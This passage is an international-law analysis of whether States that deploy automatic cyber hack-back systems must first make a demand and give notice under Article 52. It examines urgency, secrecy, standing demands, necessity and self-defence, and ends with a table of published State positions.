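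In the report by Chen and colleagues, the European members of the joint group read a secrecy exception into paragraph 2. They would allow an urgent countermeasure without notice if notice would reveal sensitive methods or capabilities. The Chinese members reply that States have not agreed on what counts as urgent in cyberspace. If urgent cases are exempt from notice, they want a stricter duty to seek a settlement, since a State can always offer to negotiate. A system that acts after twenty seconds leaves no time to seek a settlement first.

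Notice also reveals less than some supporters of secrecy suggest, since A can leave out the planned measure. The main danger is that B responds by searching its networks and closing the access A has been keeping in reserve. But if A has already demanded that B stop, B already has a reason to search, and the further notice reveals only that A is willing to act.

### Dias's two conditions

Dias would still require the demand in every case, and notice and an offer to negotiate as a general rule. She would excuse a state from giving prior notice, whether or not the matter is urgent, if notice and an offer to negotiate would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure and the opportunity to settle the dispute peacefully is not lost.

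The Air Services tribunal suggested that a genuine effort to resolve the dispute should accompany countermeasures, and Dias finds no general requirement of prior notice in that award or the other leading decisions. She also argues that by the time a State takes a countermeasure, the other side has ignored a demand, which may show that it does not want to negotiate yet. The countermeasure may even prompt it to negotiate. Dias gives the example of a State seeking reparation for genocide or serious environmental harm. Nothing is urgent because the damage is done, but the responsible State refuses to talk.

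This argument is more careful than a general appeal to secrecy, because the injured State has to show what the notice would have defeated. A preference for keeping its cyber operations confidential would not be enough. The condition about peaceful settlement also gives B a real chance to negotiate in return, once the measure has begun.

Dias's exception for non-urgent cases is still hard to reconcile with Article 52, which requires notice "before taking countermeasures" and exempts only urgent ones. Dias recognises this and answers that the notice requirement in paragraph 1(b) may not entirely reflect custom. If it does, her exception fails and she can rely only on the one for urgent countermeasures in paragraph 2.

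Her conditions suit a decision by officials better than an automatic response. Officials planning an operation over several weeks can ask whether notice would spoil it and how they will keep negotiations open. If a system is to act within seconds, they have to answer both questions in advance for every kind of attack that could trigger it, and be ready to talk to B as soon as it acts.

### A standing practice of automatic replies

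The urgency and secrecy arguments both excuse a particular countermeasure, but a government that switches on an automatic hack-back system is adopting a general practice. It may have decided months before any response that the system will never give notice. Paragraph 2 does not easily support such a decision, because it covers "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary", so a State has to justify each response by its circumstances.

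One could reply that the legal test depends on the circumstances, not on how the State assessed them. The Commission describes the standard for taking countermeasures under Article 49 as objective. If the damage was minutes away and no milder measure would have stopped it, the response was urgent and necessary even though no official considered it at the time. On this reasoning, an automatic response can qualify if the facts support it, and the State bears the risk that they do not. Whether software can recognise those facts is a separate difficulty.

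The better view is that the exception can excuse individual automatic responses but not a general practice of responding without notice. A State could, for example, let its system act without notice only when an attack targets listed infrastructure, the predicted damage is imminent, and defences inside the network have failed. A system that omitted notice whenever it detected foreign malware would treat the exception as its normal practice. Some of its responses might be lawful, but only because the circumstances happened to be urgent.

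Secrecy provides even less support for a standing practice of withholding notice. A State that never gives notice because it never wants to reveal anything no longer considers whether notice would defeat the particular measure. Dias's conditions do not allow this. She also insists on the demand, which would prevent the system from acting against a State that has received no complaint.

### Notice after the event

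Article 52 does not expressly require a State to give notice after taking an urgent countermeasure, but the commentary implies that it should. In *Countermeasures* the Commission explains that the State may act "even before any notification of the intention to do so", which suggests that urgency postpones the notice rather than cancelling it. The offer to negotiate is also still useful after the countermeasure, since B may want to settle the dispute and get its server back.

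Deeks and Dias both expect states to give notice after acting. Deeks worries that Russia would mistake an unexplained American operation for an independent breach of international law and respond with countermeasures of its own. Dias wants to keep a peaceful settlement possible.

Countermeasures are meant to induce a State to comply with its duties, which also weighs against never giving notice. B cannot change its conduct in response to pressure if it does not know who is applying it or why. An operation that remains secret may stop one attack, but it can hardly induce B to comply. A State can delay notice to protect an operation, and it may be able to keep its methods confidential permanently, but it would be much harder to justify never telling B that the operation was a countermeasure.

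An automatic system can satisfy this part of the law more easily than any other. The system can alert officials as it acts, and they can contact B within hours. They should do so quickly, because B may already be deciding how to respond to what looks like an attack.

### What each argument allows State A to do

In version one, under the urgency argument, A need not give notice of its decision if the malware threatens serious damage and A cannot stop it within its own network. A must still make a demand first, and it made none, so the automatic response is unlawful on the text of Article 52. Schmitt, who treats the demand and the notice together, would accept the response if A had a cogent argument for acting without notice. Dias would require A to make a demand first but would let it act immediately afterwards.

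A has a stronger case in version two, where it condemned the same campaign three weeks earlier. If that condemnation called on B to stop, A has made its demand, and the six-minute deadline can excuse the missing notice. B might object that A had three weeks to announce countermeasures. That weakens A's claim that it had no time, but the test in paragraph 2 is whether the countermeasure was urgent, and a new intrusion about to cause damage can make it urgent.

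The secrecy argument gives different results. Under the special rules that Deeks favours, A could disable the server in version one if it had publicly announced how it would treat such attacks and notified B soon after acting. She did not regard those rules as established custom, so A could not safely rely on them. Corn and Jensen would relax the duty of notice, but theirs is a policy argument and gives A no defence under existing law. A fails again under Dias's version of the argument because it has made no demand.

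In version two, A can meet Dias's conditions if it shows that notice during those three weeks would have let B defeat the countermeasure, for instance by closing A's access to the server, and if it then offers to negotiate. A general wish to protect its cyber capabilities would not be enough. A would also have to accept that Article 52(1)(b) may be customary law. If it is, secrecy alone would not excuse the lack of notice, and A would need to prove urgency.

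## The view that notice can be given in advance or by the system itself

An injured State may be able to respond automatically and still give notice. Officials could make the demand before an attack begins, or software could send it during the attack. If either method works, the State keeps the speed of an automatic response without needing an exception to Article 52.

Dias supplies most of the legal basis for this view, since she requires little for something to count as a demand and little delay before action may follow it. But her point about immediate action in urgent cases relies on an earlier draft of Article 52, which carries less weight than the final text.

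A State issues a standing demand before a particular hostile operation begins, intending the demand to cover that operation. State A could tie such a demand to a campaign it already knows about, or publicly warn every government that certain intrusions will trigger a response. Its system could also send State B a message seconds before acting.

### What a demand has to contain

Article 52 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) refers back to Article 43, under which an injured State that invokes another State's responsibility "shall give notice of its claim to that State". The injured State "may" also specify what the other State should do to end the breach and what form reparation should take. A demand can therefore leave out these details, but it must claim a breach and be addressed to a particular State.

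In its commentary on Article 43, the Commission was flexible about the form that notice takes. It discussed Nauru's case against Australia over phosphate mining, in which the International Court took account of press reports that Nauru's president had raised the claim in a speech. The Commission thought it enough that Australia knew of the claim from Nauru's communications, even if the evidence for them was in newspapers. This helps a government that has condemned an attack only at a press conference. But the Court was deciding whether Nauru had waited too long to sue, and informal notice is easier to accept for that purpose than as a basis for retaliation.

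Norway's position, which Roguski quotes in the Oxford Process compendium, is that the responsible State should learn of the violation, the grounds for attribution and the plan to take countermeasures. This is a sensible standard even if the law requires less, because a State can hardly answer an accusation without knowing the basis for it.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, a worked example for government lawyers, shows how little notice might be enough. A cyber operation causes a fatal air crash, and the victim State asks the State hosting the attackers' servers to investigate and shut them down. Several days later, the victim's foreign ministry publicly complains that it has had no answer. A week after that, a flood of traffic disables hundreds of the host State's government servers. According to the analysis, the foreign ministry's statement may count as a call to stop, although it does not mention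 countermeasures. The earlier request looks like the better demand, because it identified the servers and asked for something specific. In either case, the host State had at least a week to act.

### A standing demand about a known campaign

Dias would let an injured State rely on an earlier condemnation of a "continuous or recurring violation", provided the demand covers the wrongful act that prompts the countermeasure. She does not limit this to any particular kind of countermeasure. Applying it to an automatic response is a modest inference, because her condition concerns what the demand covers, not how the response starts.

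The harder issue is whether a new intrusion belongs to the old dispute. At the Oxford Process workshop, Deeks asked when a wrongful act has ceased if it consists of clusters of small cyber operations. If B's intelligence agency enters A's networks every week, A can naturally treat the intrusions as one course of conduct. After a year without intrusions, a new one looks more like a new wrong, about which A has not yet complained. In her 2020 essay Deeks notes, citing Schmitt, that a State facing a series of similar acts may continue its countermeasures after one act has ended, to end the whole pattern. By the same reasoning, a demand can presumably address the whole pattern.

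According to Dias, a responsible State's duties include stopping the breach, repairing the damage, and giving assurances and guarantees of non-repetition. A could therefore draft its demand to require that B end the campaign and promise not to resume it. If B makes no promise, part of the demand is still unmet when the next intrusion arrives, even if a month has passed without one. If B stops, gives the assurance and pays for the damage, it has complied, and A should switch off the automatic response until B commits a new breach.

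The same document could include the notice of decision. A would announce that it will answer any further intrusion in the campaign with countermeasures, which may begin automatically, and that it is ready to negotiate now. B might object that a conditional decision is not yet a "decision to take countermeasures". That objection is fair on the wording, but B still gets a chance to reconsider, which is the purpose of the notice. The offer to negotiate is also real, because B has weeks to accept it. Dias points out that States may take countermeasures while negotiations continue, so the start of talks would not oblige A to disarm its system, though leaving the system armed without telling B would be reckless.

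A collective protest could also serve as notice if it covers the wrong that the cyber response addresses. Ukraine could cite the UN General Assembly's 2022 resolution as a demand that Russia end its invasion, and could respond to the invasion by cyber means. Another country that later found Russian malware in its hospitals could not cite the resolution, because it does not cover hospitals in that country.

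A standing demand can also become outdated. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that permission for autonomous action should lapse after a fixed period unless a person renews it. They are writing about safety in power grids, but the rule would suit a standing demand well. Before renewing, an official would have to check whether B had replied, complied or shown that A had identified the wrong country.

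### A general public warning

Deeks defends giving notice in advance through a public announcement. In her election example, an American official gives a speech saying that the United States intends to take countermeasures against States that interfere with the physical processes or outcomes of its elections. At the Oxford workshop, she asked whether a blanket statement of this kind could serve as the demand. One participant argued that a State need not make a new demand if it had already made one in general terms, but the workshop did not settle whether a general demand is possible.

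Advance notice conflicts with the wording of Article 52, which requires the injured State to call on "the responsible State" to perform duties that arise only from a breach. Before the breach, no State is responsible and there is nothing to stop or repair. B can learn from a speech in January which conduct A considers unlawful, but not that A holds B responsible for an intrusion in June. If B's foreign ministry knows nothing about the operation, it has no reason to think the speech concerns B.

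A general warning is still worth giving. Deeks argues that it makes B less likely to mistake a countermeasure for an unprovoked attack, although she accepts that B could still do so. One drawback is that a State that publishes a list of unlawful operations gives other governments a standard to apply to its own. Deeks recommends that the United States tell Russia and China in bilateral talks what it will not tolerate. If it also raised past intrusions in those talks and called on the other side to stop them, it would be making a demand about a known campaign, which would be a much better demand than a speech.

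### A message sent by the system

Dias, Deeks and Roguski discuss demands that governments make, and none of them proposes letting software send a demand seconds before it acts. The case for doing so is an inference. If a state may act immediately after making a demand, and may send the demand and the notice of its decision together, as the International Law Commission allowed, a single automatic message could serve as both.

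The nearest practical proposal comes from Yazdinejad and colleagues, who want automated defences to send "neighbour-impact notifications" through channels that operators have arranged beforehand. They would judge the arrangement partly by how long the notifications take to reach the neighbour. These notifications are used to coordinate the work of power companies and do not accuse a State of anything. The proposal also requires a system to ask a person for authorisation or reduce its own powers when an action would affect somebody else's network. A hack-back would trigger that rule, so the paper supports automated notification more than the automatic strike that would follow it.

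A machine-sent message can at least identify a breach that has already happened, because it describes the intrusion under way, but only if the intrusion is B's own act. Suppose instead that private hackers are using a server in B, and B's only possible wrong is failing to stop them. On CCDCOE's analysis, a State breaches that duty when it knows or should know of the operation and does not take feasible measures to end it. If B first learns of the hackers from A's message, it has not yet breached the duty. A system that acts twenty seconds later would be responding before B had committed any wrong.

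Under the law of treaties, a head of State, head of government or foreign minister represents the State without having to prove their authority. The Articles on State Responsibility do not list who may make a demand for a State, and it would be odd to reject one because it came from a defence ministry. Software has no authority to speak for A, but it does not need any if a competent official has approved the text, the recipients and the conditions for sending it. The message is then A's, just as a diplomatic note is when a courier delivers it.

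The difficulty lies in what the software adds to the message. If officials have already concluded that State B is behind a campaign, the system only reports another incident. In a new dispute, the system would select which government to accuse, and no official would have considered the accusation. A prudent government would let its system send demands only to States that officials had named beforehand.

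Private operators raise a further problem, because Yazdinejad and colleagues expect them to run most agentic defences. An alert from a power company in State A to a hosting company in State B is a complaint between businesses. It becomes a demand from one State to another only if A's government has authorised the company to speak for it, and the message makes that clear and reaches B's government.

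An offer to negotiate that expires in twenty seconds is close to a formality. A can reply that Article 52 requires an offer, not completed negotiations, and that talks can begin after the response. This is reasonable if somebody is available to talk. A would need an officer on duty with the power to pause the system, and the system would have to check whether the attack had stopped. In CCDCOE's scenario, the victim State must end its countermeasure as soon as the host State complies, even if the operation is still running. The system would therefore also have to detect compliance for its demand to be a real one.

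If A's system sends B a demand after every serious alert, and most of the alerts are false, B's officials will soon stop reading the demands.

### Getting the message to State B

The traditional channel is a diplomatic note, which an embassy delivers to the foreign ministry. The note clearly identifies the sender and recipient and can set out the evidence. Because delivery takes hours or days, it suits a standing demand but is too slow for a six-minute emergency.

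In 2024 the United Nations opened a global directory of contact points for cyber incidents, in which States can list diplomatic and technical contacts. Participation is voluntary, and a listing does not commit a State to answer within minutes. A should send a machine-sent demand to the diplomatic contact, who works for the government and whose job is to pass such messages on. A should also send it to the technical contact, who may be better placed to find the server.

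National incident-response teams, which coordinate the handling of serious attacks, also exchange warnings directly. They are often the quickest way to reach someone who can disconnect a machine. But the receiving team may treat a message as a request for technical help, and some teams have no authority to receive a legal claim. The message should therefore state that it is a demand from A's government and ask the team to forward it to the foreign ministry.

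Some rival governments have hotlines. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to handle questions about cyber incidents through their nuclear risk reduction centres, set up in the 1980s to exchange arms-control messages. They also arranged a direct telephone line between senior officials. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the Obama administration had used a secure channel to Moscow on 31 October 2016 to complain about malicious activity against American election systems. Russia confirmed receipt the next day and sent a denial after the election. The message reached the State, but even the acknowledgement took far longer than six minutes.

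Advance or automated notice does not help if the response cuts off B's reply. Countermeasures must respect the inviolability of diplomatic and consular premises, archives and documents, a rule Dias explains partly by the need to keep communication open. Deeks's hypothetical response disables a server that carries the Russian Foreign Ministry's communications, which is a poor target for a government that also wants to deliver a notice and receive an answer. A's system should check that a server does not carry B's official communications before disabling it.

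### A sample notice for State A

Suppose that A's embassy delivered a note on 3 March. The note attributed the campaign to B, summarised the grounds, called on B to end it and promise not to resume it, and announced that A might answer further intrusions automatically. On 24 March the system detects the malware at 14:02:00 and predicts damage at 14:08:00. Within five seconds it sends this message to B's diplomatic and technical contacts, with a copy to A's duty officer:

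> The Government of State A holds State B responsible for an ongoing intrusion into State A's tax network from a server in State B at the address below. The intrusion is part of the campaign described in our note of 3 March, which sets out the grounds for attribution. We call on State B to stop it now. If it has not stopped by 14:07:40, State A will take countermeasures. State A offers to negotiate. Our duty officer is available at the number below and can suspend the countermeasures.

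The message includes the server's address but not the planned measure. B's officials need the address to find the machine quickly, but an attacker who sees it can move the malware or trigger it early. If A thinks that is likely, it can describe the affected network instead, though B will then find it harder to comply.

The system then waits until 14:07:40, the last moment it can prevent the damage. It does nothing if the intrusion ends or the duty officer suspends the response before then. Otherwise it disconnects the server, and an official telephones B's foreign ministry as soon as possible. The response is still automatic, because it goes ahead unless somebody intervenes.

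Because of the note of 3 March, B has had three weeks to consider the claim and needs to deal with only the new incident in the five minutes and forty seconds. Without the note, B would have to do both in that time.

### The comparison with naval mines

For more than a century, international law has dealt with devices that act alone. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 regulates automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. States at war must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping. If they stop watching their anchored mines, they must notify shipowners of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit, and send the same notice to governments through diplomatic channels. A neutral State that mines its own coast must warn shipowners in advance.

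People, rather than the mine, give the notice, often long before any ship approaches, and the mine then explodes without any further decision. This supports the idea of a standing demand, because it shows that States have accepted a separation between a human warning and an automatic act. The Convention also requires a drifting mine to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it, which is an early example of a time limit on an automatic device.

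In the *Corfu Channel* case, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, during peacetime, with heavy loss of life. The International Court held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned shipping. It based this duty on elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and the principle, quoted by CCDCOE, that a State must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" against other States' rights. The Hague Convention did not apply because it governs wartime.

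The Court also considered the possibility that the mines had been laid only the night before. A general notice to all shipping might then have been impossible, but Albania could still have warned the approaching ships, which its lookouts had seen almost two hours before the first explosion. The shortage of time reduced Albania's duty to warn but did not remove it. By analogy, A should send B a short message when it has no time for a full diplomatic note.

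The comparison fails in an important respect, though, because a mine warning lets ships avoid a danger, and the ships need not have done anything wrong. A State that makes a demand is accusing another State of a breach and asking it to stop. B cannot avoid A's hack-back as a ship avoids mines, and it may want to reply that A has the wrong country. A published danger zone is therefore more like a general public warning than a demand, and a general warning does not satisfy Article 52.

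A mine also stays where it is laid, while a hack-back enters another State's territory. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain told Albania beforehand that it would sweep the strait for mines, and did so three weeks after the explosions without Albania's consent. The Court still found that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty. Advance notice is one condition for a countermeasure and cannot make an intrusion lawful by itself.

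### What this means for the server in State B

In version one, A has no standing demand, and a general public warning would not supply one, so A must rely on the message from its system. If the system disables the server twenty seconds after sending the message, A can cite Dias's view that action may immediately follow a demand, but B has had no opportunity to respond and disabling the server is probably unlawful. A's case improves if the system waits until the last safe moment and reaches an official in B who could stop the attack. Even then, the software would have chosen which government to accuse, unless officials had already linked the attackers to B. A should not build a defence system on the assumption that this case would succeed.

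In version two, A can act automatically and still give notice. Its condemnation three weeks earlier serves as the demand if it named B, called on B to stop, and covers the new intrusion as part of the same campaign. If A also announced countermeasures and offered talks at that time, it met both duties before the attack began. Otherwise, the system's message can give notice of the decision and make the offer, though B has only minutes to consider them. A's response would then satisfy Article 52(1), provided that B had not already complied and the system was right to treat the intrusion as part of the campaign.

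## The view that automatic systems should use only responses that need no notice

A State can avoid most of the argument about Article 52 by not letting automatic systems take countermeasures. Stroppa comes close to this position. She argues that current systems cannot judge whether a hostile operation is unlawful, which State is behind it, or how strong a response the law allows. She concludes that countermeasures, the plea of necessity and self-defence all need some human involvement, and that a system should act alone only in retorsion and should do so cautiously.

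The demand and the notice of decision come from the law of countermeasures, so a response with another legal basis does not need them. Each basis has its own conditions, though, which software can also fail to meet.

### Defence inside the State's own network

A State does not have to give notice before isolating an infected machine or blocking traffic at its border router, because it is managing its own equipment. The legal scholar Samuli Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, applies the same reasoning to software that protects a State's own drones and vessels, even when they operate off another country's coast.

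International law requires little of A here beyond keeping the effects within its own territory, but automatic rerouting could disrupt networks in another country. As Schmitt explains, a State can violate sovereignty without intending to. If the rerouting did serious damage abroad, A could not escape responsibility by saying that its system was only defending itself.

### Retorsion

A State can answer any hostile act with retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful, without showing that the act was unlawful or that a particular State was behind it.

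The familiar examples of responses that need no notice are political decisions that no sensible government would leave to software. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 after a cyber operation against its government systems. *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a speech Suella Braverman gave that year as British Attorney General, mentions economic sanctions and exclusion from international groupings.

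Stroppa's cyber examples suit a machine better. A system could send warnings to the foreign operatives, slow their operation down, or watch them through a honeypot, which is a decoy that attracts intruders. The Tallinn Manual adds the example of using an access control list to refuse communications from another State. The technique is the same as ordinary blocking, but refusing all traffic from a country is also an unfriendly act towards it.

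Such a block is retorsion only if no treaty forbids it. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, for instance, lets a member suspend international service if it immediately notifies the other members. Blocking one server is unlikely to trigger that duty, but cutting off all traffic from B might.

Stroppa goes further and suggests letting a system gain access to the adversary's network without using it, so that officials could then decide what to do. This would save them time, but it is a riskier task to automate than blocking. Most scholars think peacetime cyber espionage is lawful, but Stroppa acknowledges research suggesting that States tend to see it as a violation of sovereignty. If the system damaged data while gaining access, the intrusion would probably no longer be retorsion.

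Access also creates risks for everyone else. The legal scholar Henning Lahmann (2020) points out in *"Hacking Back" by States and the Uneasy Place of Necessity* that a government planning to hack back has to keep software flaws secret so that it can exploit them. The longer it keeps them secret, the more likely criminals or other States are to find the same flaws.

### Whether disabling a foreign server needs an excuse

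The United Kingdom's position would allow much more. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, denied that international law contains a specific rule against violating another State's sovereignty in cyberspace. Braverman repeated in 2022 that the general concept of sovereignty is not enough to establish such a rule. On this view, a peacetime cyber operation is unlawful if it uses force or coercively intervenes in matters that the other State may decide for itself, but merely entering a foreign network is not a breach.

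Disabling the server in B could then be retorsion, which requires no demand or notice. A can also rely on Schmitt's argument that active defence usually does not count as intervention, because B is not free to decide whether to attack other countries' networks.

The British view still sets some limits. Braverman reads coercion broadly, and her examples of possible intervention include disabling hospital computers and cutting off power to homes. However, Schmitt and Haataja both think intervention requires intent. If A's system accidentally shut down a hospital's computers and the harm was not serious enough to count as force, the British view might leave B with no breach to complain about. This is a serious weakness for automatic operations, where accidents are the main worry.

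Most States have rejected the British position, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Haataja lists France, Germany, Iran, the Netherlands and New Zealand among the States that treat sovereignty as a rule. The US Defense Department took a view like Britain's in a 2017 memorandum, but the United States has since moved away from it.

These States still disagree about how much interference breaches the rule. France and Iran appear to treat any unauthorised entry as a breach, whereas New Zealand says that not every intrusion is one. Schmitt finds that, under the prevailing view, at least a permanent loss of function is a breach, but the law on lesser effects is unsettled. A could therefore argue, even against a State that accepts the rule, that disconnecting a server for an hour does not breach it. The argument would fail if the server was used to collect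 taxes or run an election, because interfering with functions that belong only to governments can violate sovereignty without doing any damage.

A's lawyers could reasonably make these arguments after an incident. But A would be unwise to build an automatic system that relies on them, because B will probably apply the majority view and treat the operation as a breach.

### Action with the territorial State's consent

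A State cannot complain about an act it has validly agreed to. If B has consented, A owes it no demand or notice under Article 52. But getting that consent takes more communication than Article 52 requires, because B has to say yes.

Allies could arrange this in advance. B might agree to let A's system disconnect certain kinds of hijacked machines on B's territory, which would help both countries. Schmitt describes an autonomous tool that detects criminal activity and enters the criminals' systems to disable them or collect evidence. If those systems are abroad, using the tool violates the other State's sovereignty unless that State consents.

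Consent has to come from the government, so permission from a hosting company is not enough. A must also stay within the terms of that consent. An automatic system could easily exceed them by disabling a server that turns out to be in a third country, by wiping a machine it was allowed only to disconnect, or by continuing after B has withdrawn its consent. This option is also no use against a government that ordered the attack.

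### The plea of necessity

On 18 March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall carrying more than 100,000 tons of crude oil. When other efforts to control the spill failed, British jets bombed the ship to burn the oil before it reached the coast. Lahmann calls the bombing a textbook case of necessity.

The plea of necessity, in Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, depends on the danger to the State that acts. The other State need not have done anything wrong, and the danger may even come from a natural disaster. State A therefore does not have to show that the malware breaches international law or find out who sent it. Article 25 contains no equivalent of Article 52. A demand to stop a breach would make little sense if nobody had committed one.

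Schmitt sees an advantage for automatic systems here. Their effects may spread to a country that had nothing to do with the attack, and necessity can excuse that where a countermeasure cannot. In exchange, Article 25 sets strict conditions:

- **An essential interest.** Schmitt stresses that the interest must be essential, and that it is not enough for the infrastructure to be important. An attack on a power company's billing system might not threaten the supply of electricity.
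- **A grave and imminent peril.** Lahmann thinks the peril usually ends when the operation does, but remains imminent while a foreign server is still controlling the malware.
- **No other way to protect the interest.** According to Lahmann, most pleas of necessity fail on this point. A must first exhaust the defences that intrude on nobody.
- **No serious harm to another State's essential interests**, or to those of the international community.
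- **No contribution by A to the situation.** B might argue that A had left a known flaw unrepaired for months.

A also cannot plead necessity if the duty it breaches rules out that plea. Lahmann therefore holds that necessity can never excuse a use of force that the UN Charter prohibits, but the Tallinn Manual's experts disagreed among themselves about this.

Necessity removes the formal duty to make a demand, but its third condition can still require something close to notice. If A has time to ask B to shut down the server and B might do it, a hack-back is not yet the only way, so A may have to ask first.

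A system probably could not apply all these conditions by itself. France's published position is that a State cannot invoke necessity systematically and must make a discretionary political decision in each case. Stroppa relies on this position, which fits the plea's exceptional character. Schmitt is more permissive and accepts that a very carefully programmed system might sometimes act lawfully. Officials can decide beforehand that the power grid serves an essential interest, but they cannot yet know that a particular attack will put it in grave danger or that every other defence will fail.

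Lahmann's main concern is that States will invoke necessity routinely. The plea is meant for rare and unforeseen events, but attacks on critical infrastructure keep happening, and States are regularly unable to identify the attacker quickly. If they hack back under the plea each time, the exception will gradually become the rule, and the law will be less stable and predictable. He writes mainly about hack-backs that people carry out and sets aside the further questions about automation, but his concern applies even more strongly to a system programmed to invoke necessity whenever certain conditions appear.

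After the *Torrey Canyon* accident, governments expected more like it, so in 1969 they adopted a convention on when a coastal State may intervene. Lahmann proposes similar rules for cyber emergencies. A State that wanted to hack into a privately owned server would first inform the server's operator and the State where the server is located, so that they could stop the harmful activity themselves. It could go ahead only if they were unable or unwilling to do so, or if the case was extremely urgent. Afterwards an independent body would assess what had happened, and the State would pay compensation if it had hit an uninvolved system or acted disproportionately.

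Lahmann applies this to the 2007 attacks on Estonia. Estonian authorities traced most of the hostile traffic to servers in Russia and asked Russia to stop it, but Russia ignored the request. Under his rules, Estonia could then have intervened electronically on Russian territory.

The proposal is sensible, though Lahmann concedes that it might make hack-backs more common. It would restore the notice requirement in all but the most urgent cases, so necessity would not generally free automatic systems from giving notice.

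### Self-defence

Self-defence permits the most forceful response. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a State's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs" and does not require it to warn the attacker. The State must report its measures to the Security Council immediately after taking them. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice said that a missing report may suggest that the State did not believe it was acting in self-defence. A system can record what it detected and did, but officials will have to explain why the incoming operation was an armed attack.

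The International Court of Justice reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force and judges them by their scale and effects. New Zealand gives the example of a cyber operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling and causes serious damage and loss of life. The Tallinn Manual excludes spying, data theft and brief interruptions of non-essential services.

States disagree about which borderline cyber operations count as armed attacks. France would count an operation that caused considerable economic damage, while Germany and Estonia are among those that require death, injury or physical damage. The United States claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. Stroppa reports that no State or international organisation had yet classed a cyber operation as an armed attack.

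If A's system misclassifies a lesser intrusion as an armed attack and responds with force, A violates the Charter's prohibition on force, and B may claim a right to defend itself. Haataja warns that automatic hack-backs could escalate a conflict at machine speed.

State A could not easily excuse the error. The Tallinn Manual's experts would excuse a reasonable mistake of fact, although Schmitt reads a judgment of the International Court as suggesting otherwise. He has no doubt that a mistake of law, including one about where the threshold lies, never excuses a State. A government that programs the wrong threshold into its system has made a mistake of law, and the system may repeat it in every incident.

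Haataja adds that deciding whether an armed attack has taken place involves political and strategic judgements that nobody can write into code. The response must also be necessary and proportionate. For these reasons, self-defence is the option least suited to a machine acting alone, even though it needs no prior notice.

### Whether these options are too weak

Haataja's hypothetical system, Chaos, illustrates critics' objection to this view. Chaos protects a government's networks by blocking malicious traffic. When blocking fails, it traces the attack to its source and disrupts the computers behind it. Few States would object to the tracing, but the disruption probably violates sovereignty. If Chaos may use only responses that need no notice, it usually has to stop after tracing the attack, even though its own defences have already failed.

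This objection is fair, but it applies to fewer attacks than it seems to. If malware needs orders from a foreign server, A can often stop it by cutting the connection at its own border. If the malware can run without orders, disabling the server will not stop it. A hack-back is most useful when A cannot cut the connection itself. For example, a flood of traffic might fill the cables before it reaches A's equipment, or disconnecting a hospital might harm its patients.

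Necessity may cover the worst of these cases, if an official is available to invoke it. It does not cover attacks that are serious but not grave enough, such as one that closes a tax office for two weeks. If officials cannot lawfully order a countermeasure to such an attack in time, A has to bear the damage.

That is a real drawback, but probably worth accepting, because A's losses in these cases are usually repairable, while a mistaken hack-back may harm a country that did nothing wrong. The arrangement works only if governments are honest about what counts as an emergency. A State barred from taking automatic countermeasures will be tempted to call every intrusion a grave peril, the habit Lahmann fears.

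### The first six minutes in State A

In both versions of the example, A's system can isolate the infected machines and block the server in B within seconds. These steps would remain lawful even if B turned out to be the wrong country.

If they fail, the system alerts an official, who may still have most of the six minutes. In version two, the official may be able to order a countermeasure at once, treating the earlier condemnation as the demand. In version one, the official must first make a demand or rely on necessity. A claim of necessity would be plausible if the malware was about to cut off a region's electricity in winter, but much harder to defend if A had good backups and stood to lose a few days of tax records.

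## What States have said and done about notice in cyberspace

In version one of the example, customary law determines whether State A has to make a demand before it disables the server. States create customary law, so what governments say and do matters more than what scholars recommend. Dias explains that practice includes official statements and diplomatic protests as well as physical acts. A government that publishes its view of the rules therefore provides some evidence of both practice and what it accepts as law.

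### The published positions

CCDCOE's online collection of State positions, *Countermeasures*, covers statements up to April 2024. Four more governments published positions in 2025. Colombia accepts countermeasures and encourages the injured State to try direct dialogue first (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Colombia, *Colombia's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, 2025). CADE's short news summary, *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, covers New Zealand, South Korea and Thailand.

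In 2026 Israel and Cuba said they had submitted their own papers, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The Global Mechanism is the UN's permanent forum on the security of digital technologies.

| State and date | Prior demand | Notice of decision | Reason for any exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2017 | No rule stated | No rule stated | Wants to keep countermeasures out of cyberspace |
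| Cuba, 2017 | No rule stated | No rule stated | Opposes unilateral punitive action |
| France, 2019 | No clear exception | Required, with exceptions | Need to protect its rights; attackers hide their tracks |
| Netherlands, 2019 | Must invoke the other State's responsibility; no exception stated | Required in principle | Need for immediate action to enforce rights and prevent further damage |
| Israel, 2020 | Not mentioned | No absolute duty | Speed; the other side may thwart the measure |
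| Brazil, 2021 | No rule stated | No rule stated | Doubts that custom settles when countermeasures are lawful |
| Italy, 2021 | Generally required; exception probably applies | Generally required, with an exception | Need for immediate action |
| Norway, 2021 | Should report the violation and the grounds for attribution | Should announce its intention, with exceptions | Secrecy, or loss of the measure's effect |
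| Switzerland, 2021 | Required in principle; exception probably applies | Required in principle, including the planned measures | Need for an immediate response |
| United Kingdom, 2018 and 2021 | Not always required (2021) | Not always required | Secrecy |
| United States, 2016, 2020 and 2021 | Generally required, except in urgent cases (2021) | Required on the "traditional view", but States differ (2020) | Urgency; in 2020 also noted other States' concern for secrecy |
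| Canada, 2022 | Not mentioned | State practice must define the scope | The nature of cyberspace |
| Costa Rica, 2023 | Required, with an exception | Required, with an exception | Compliance would defeat the measure's purpose |
| Czech Republic, February 2024 | Required | Required, except in urgent cases | Urgency |
| Austria, April 2024 | Required | Required, but may not apply in urgent cases | Urgency |
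| Colombia, 2025 | No rule stated; encourages dialogue | No rule stated | None stated |
| New Zealand, South Korea and Thailand, 2025 | None in CADE's summary | None in CADE's summary | None in CADE's summary |
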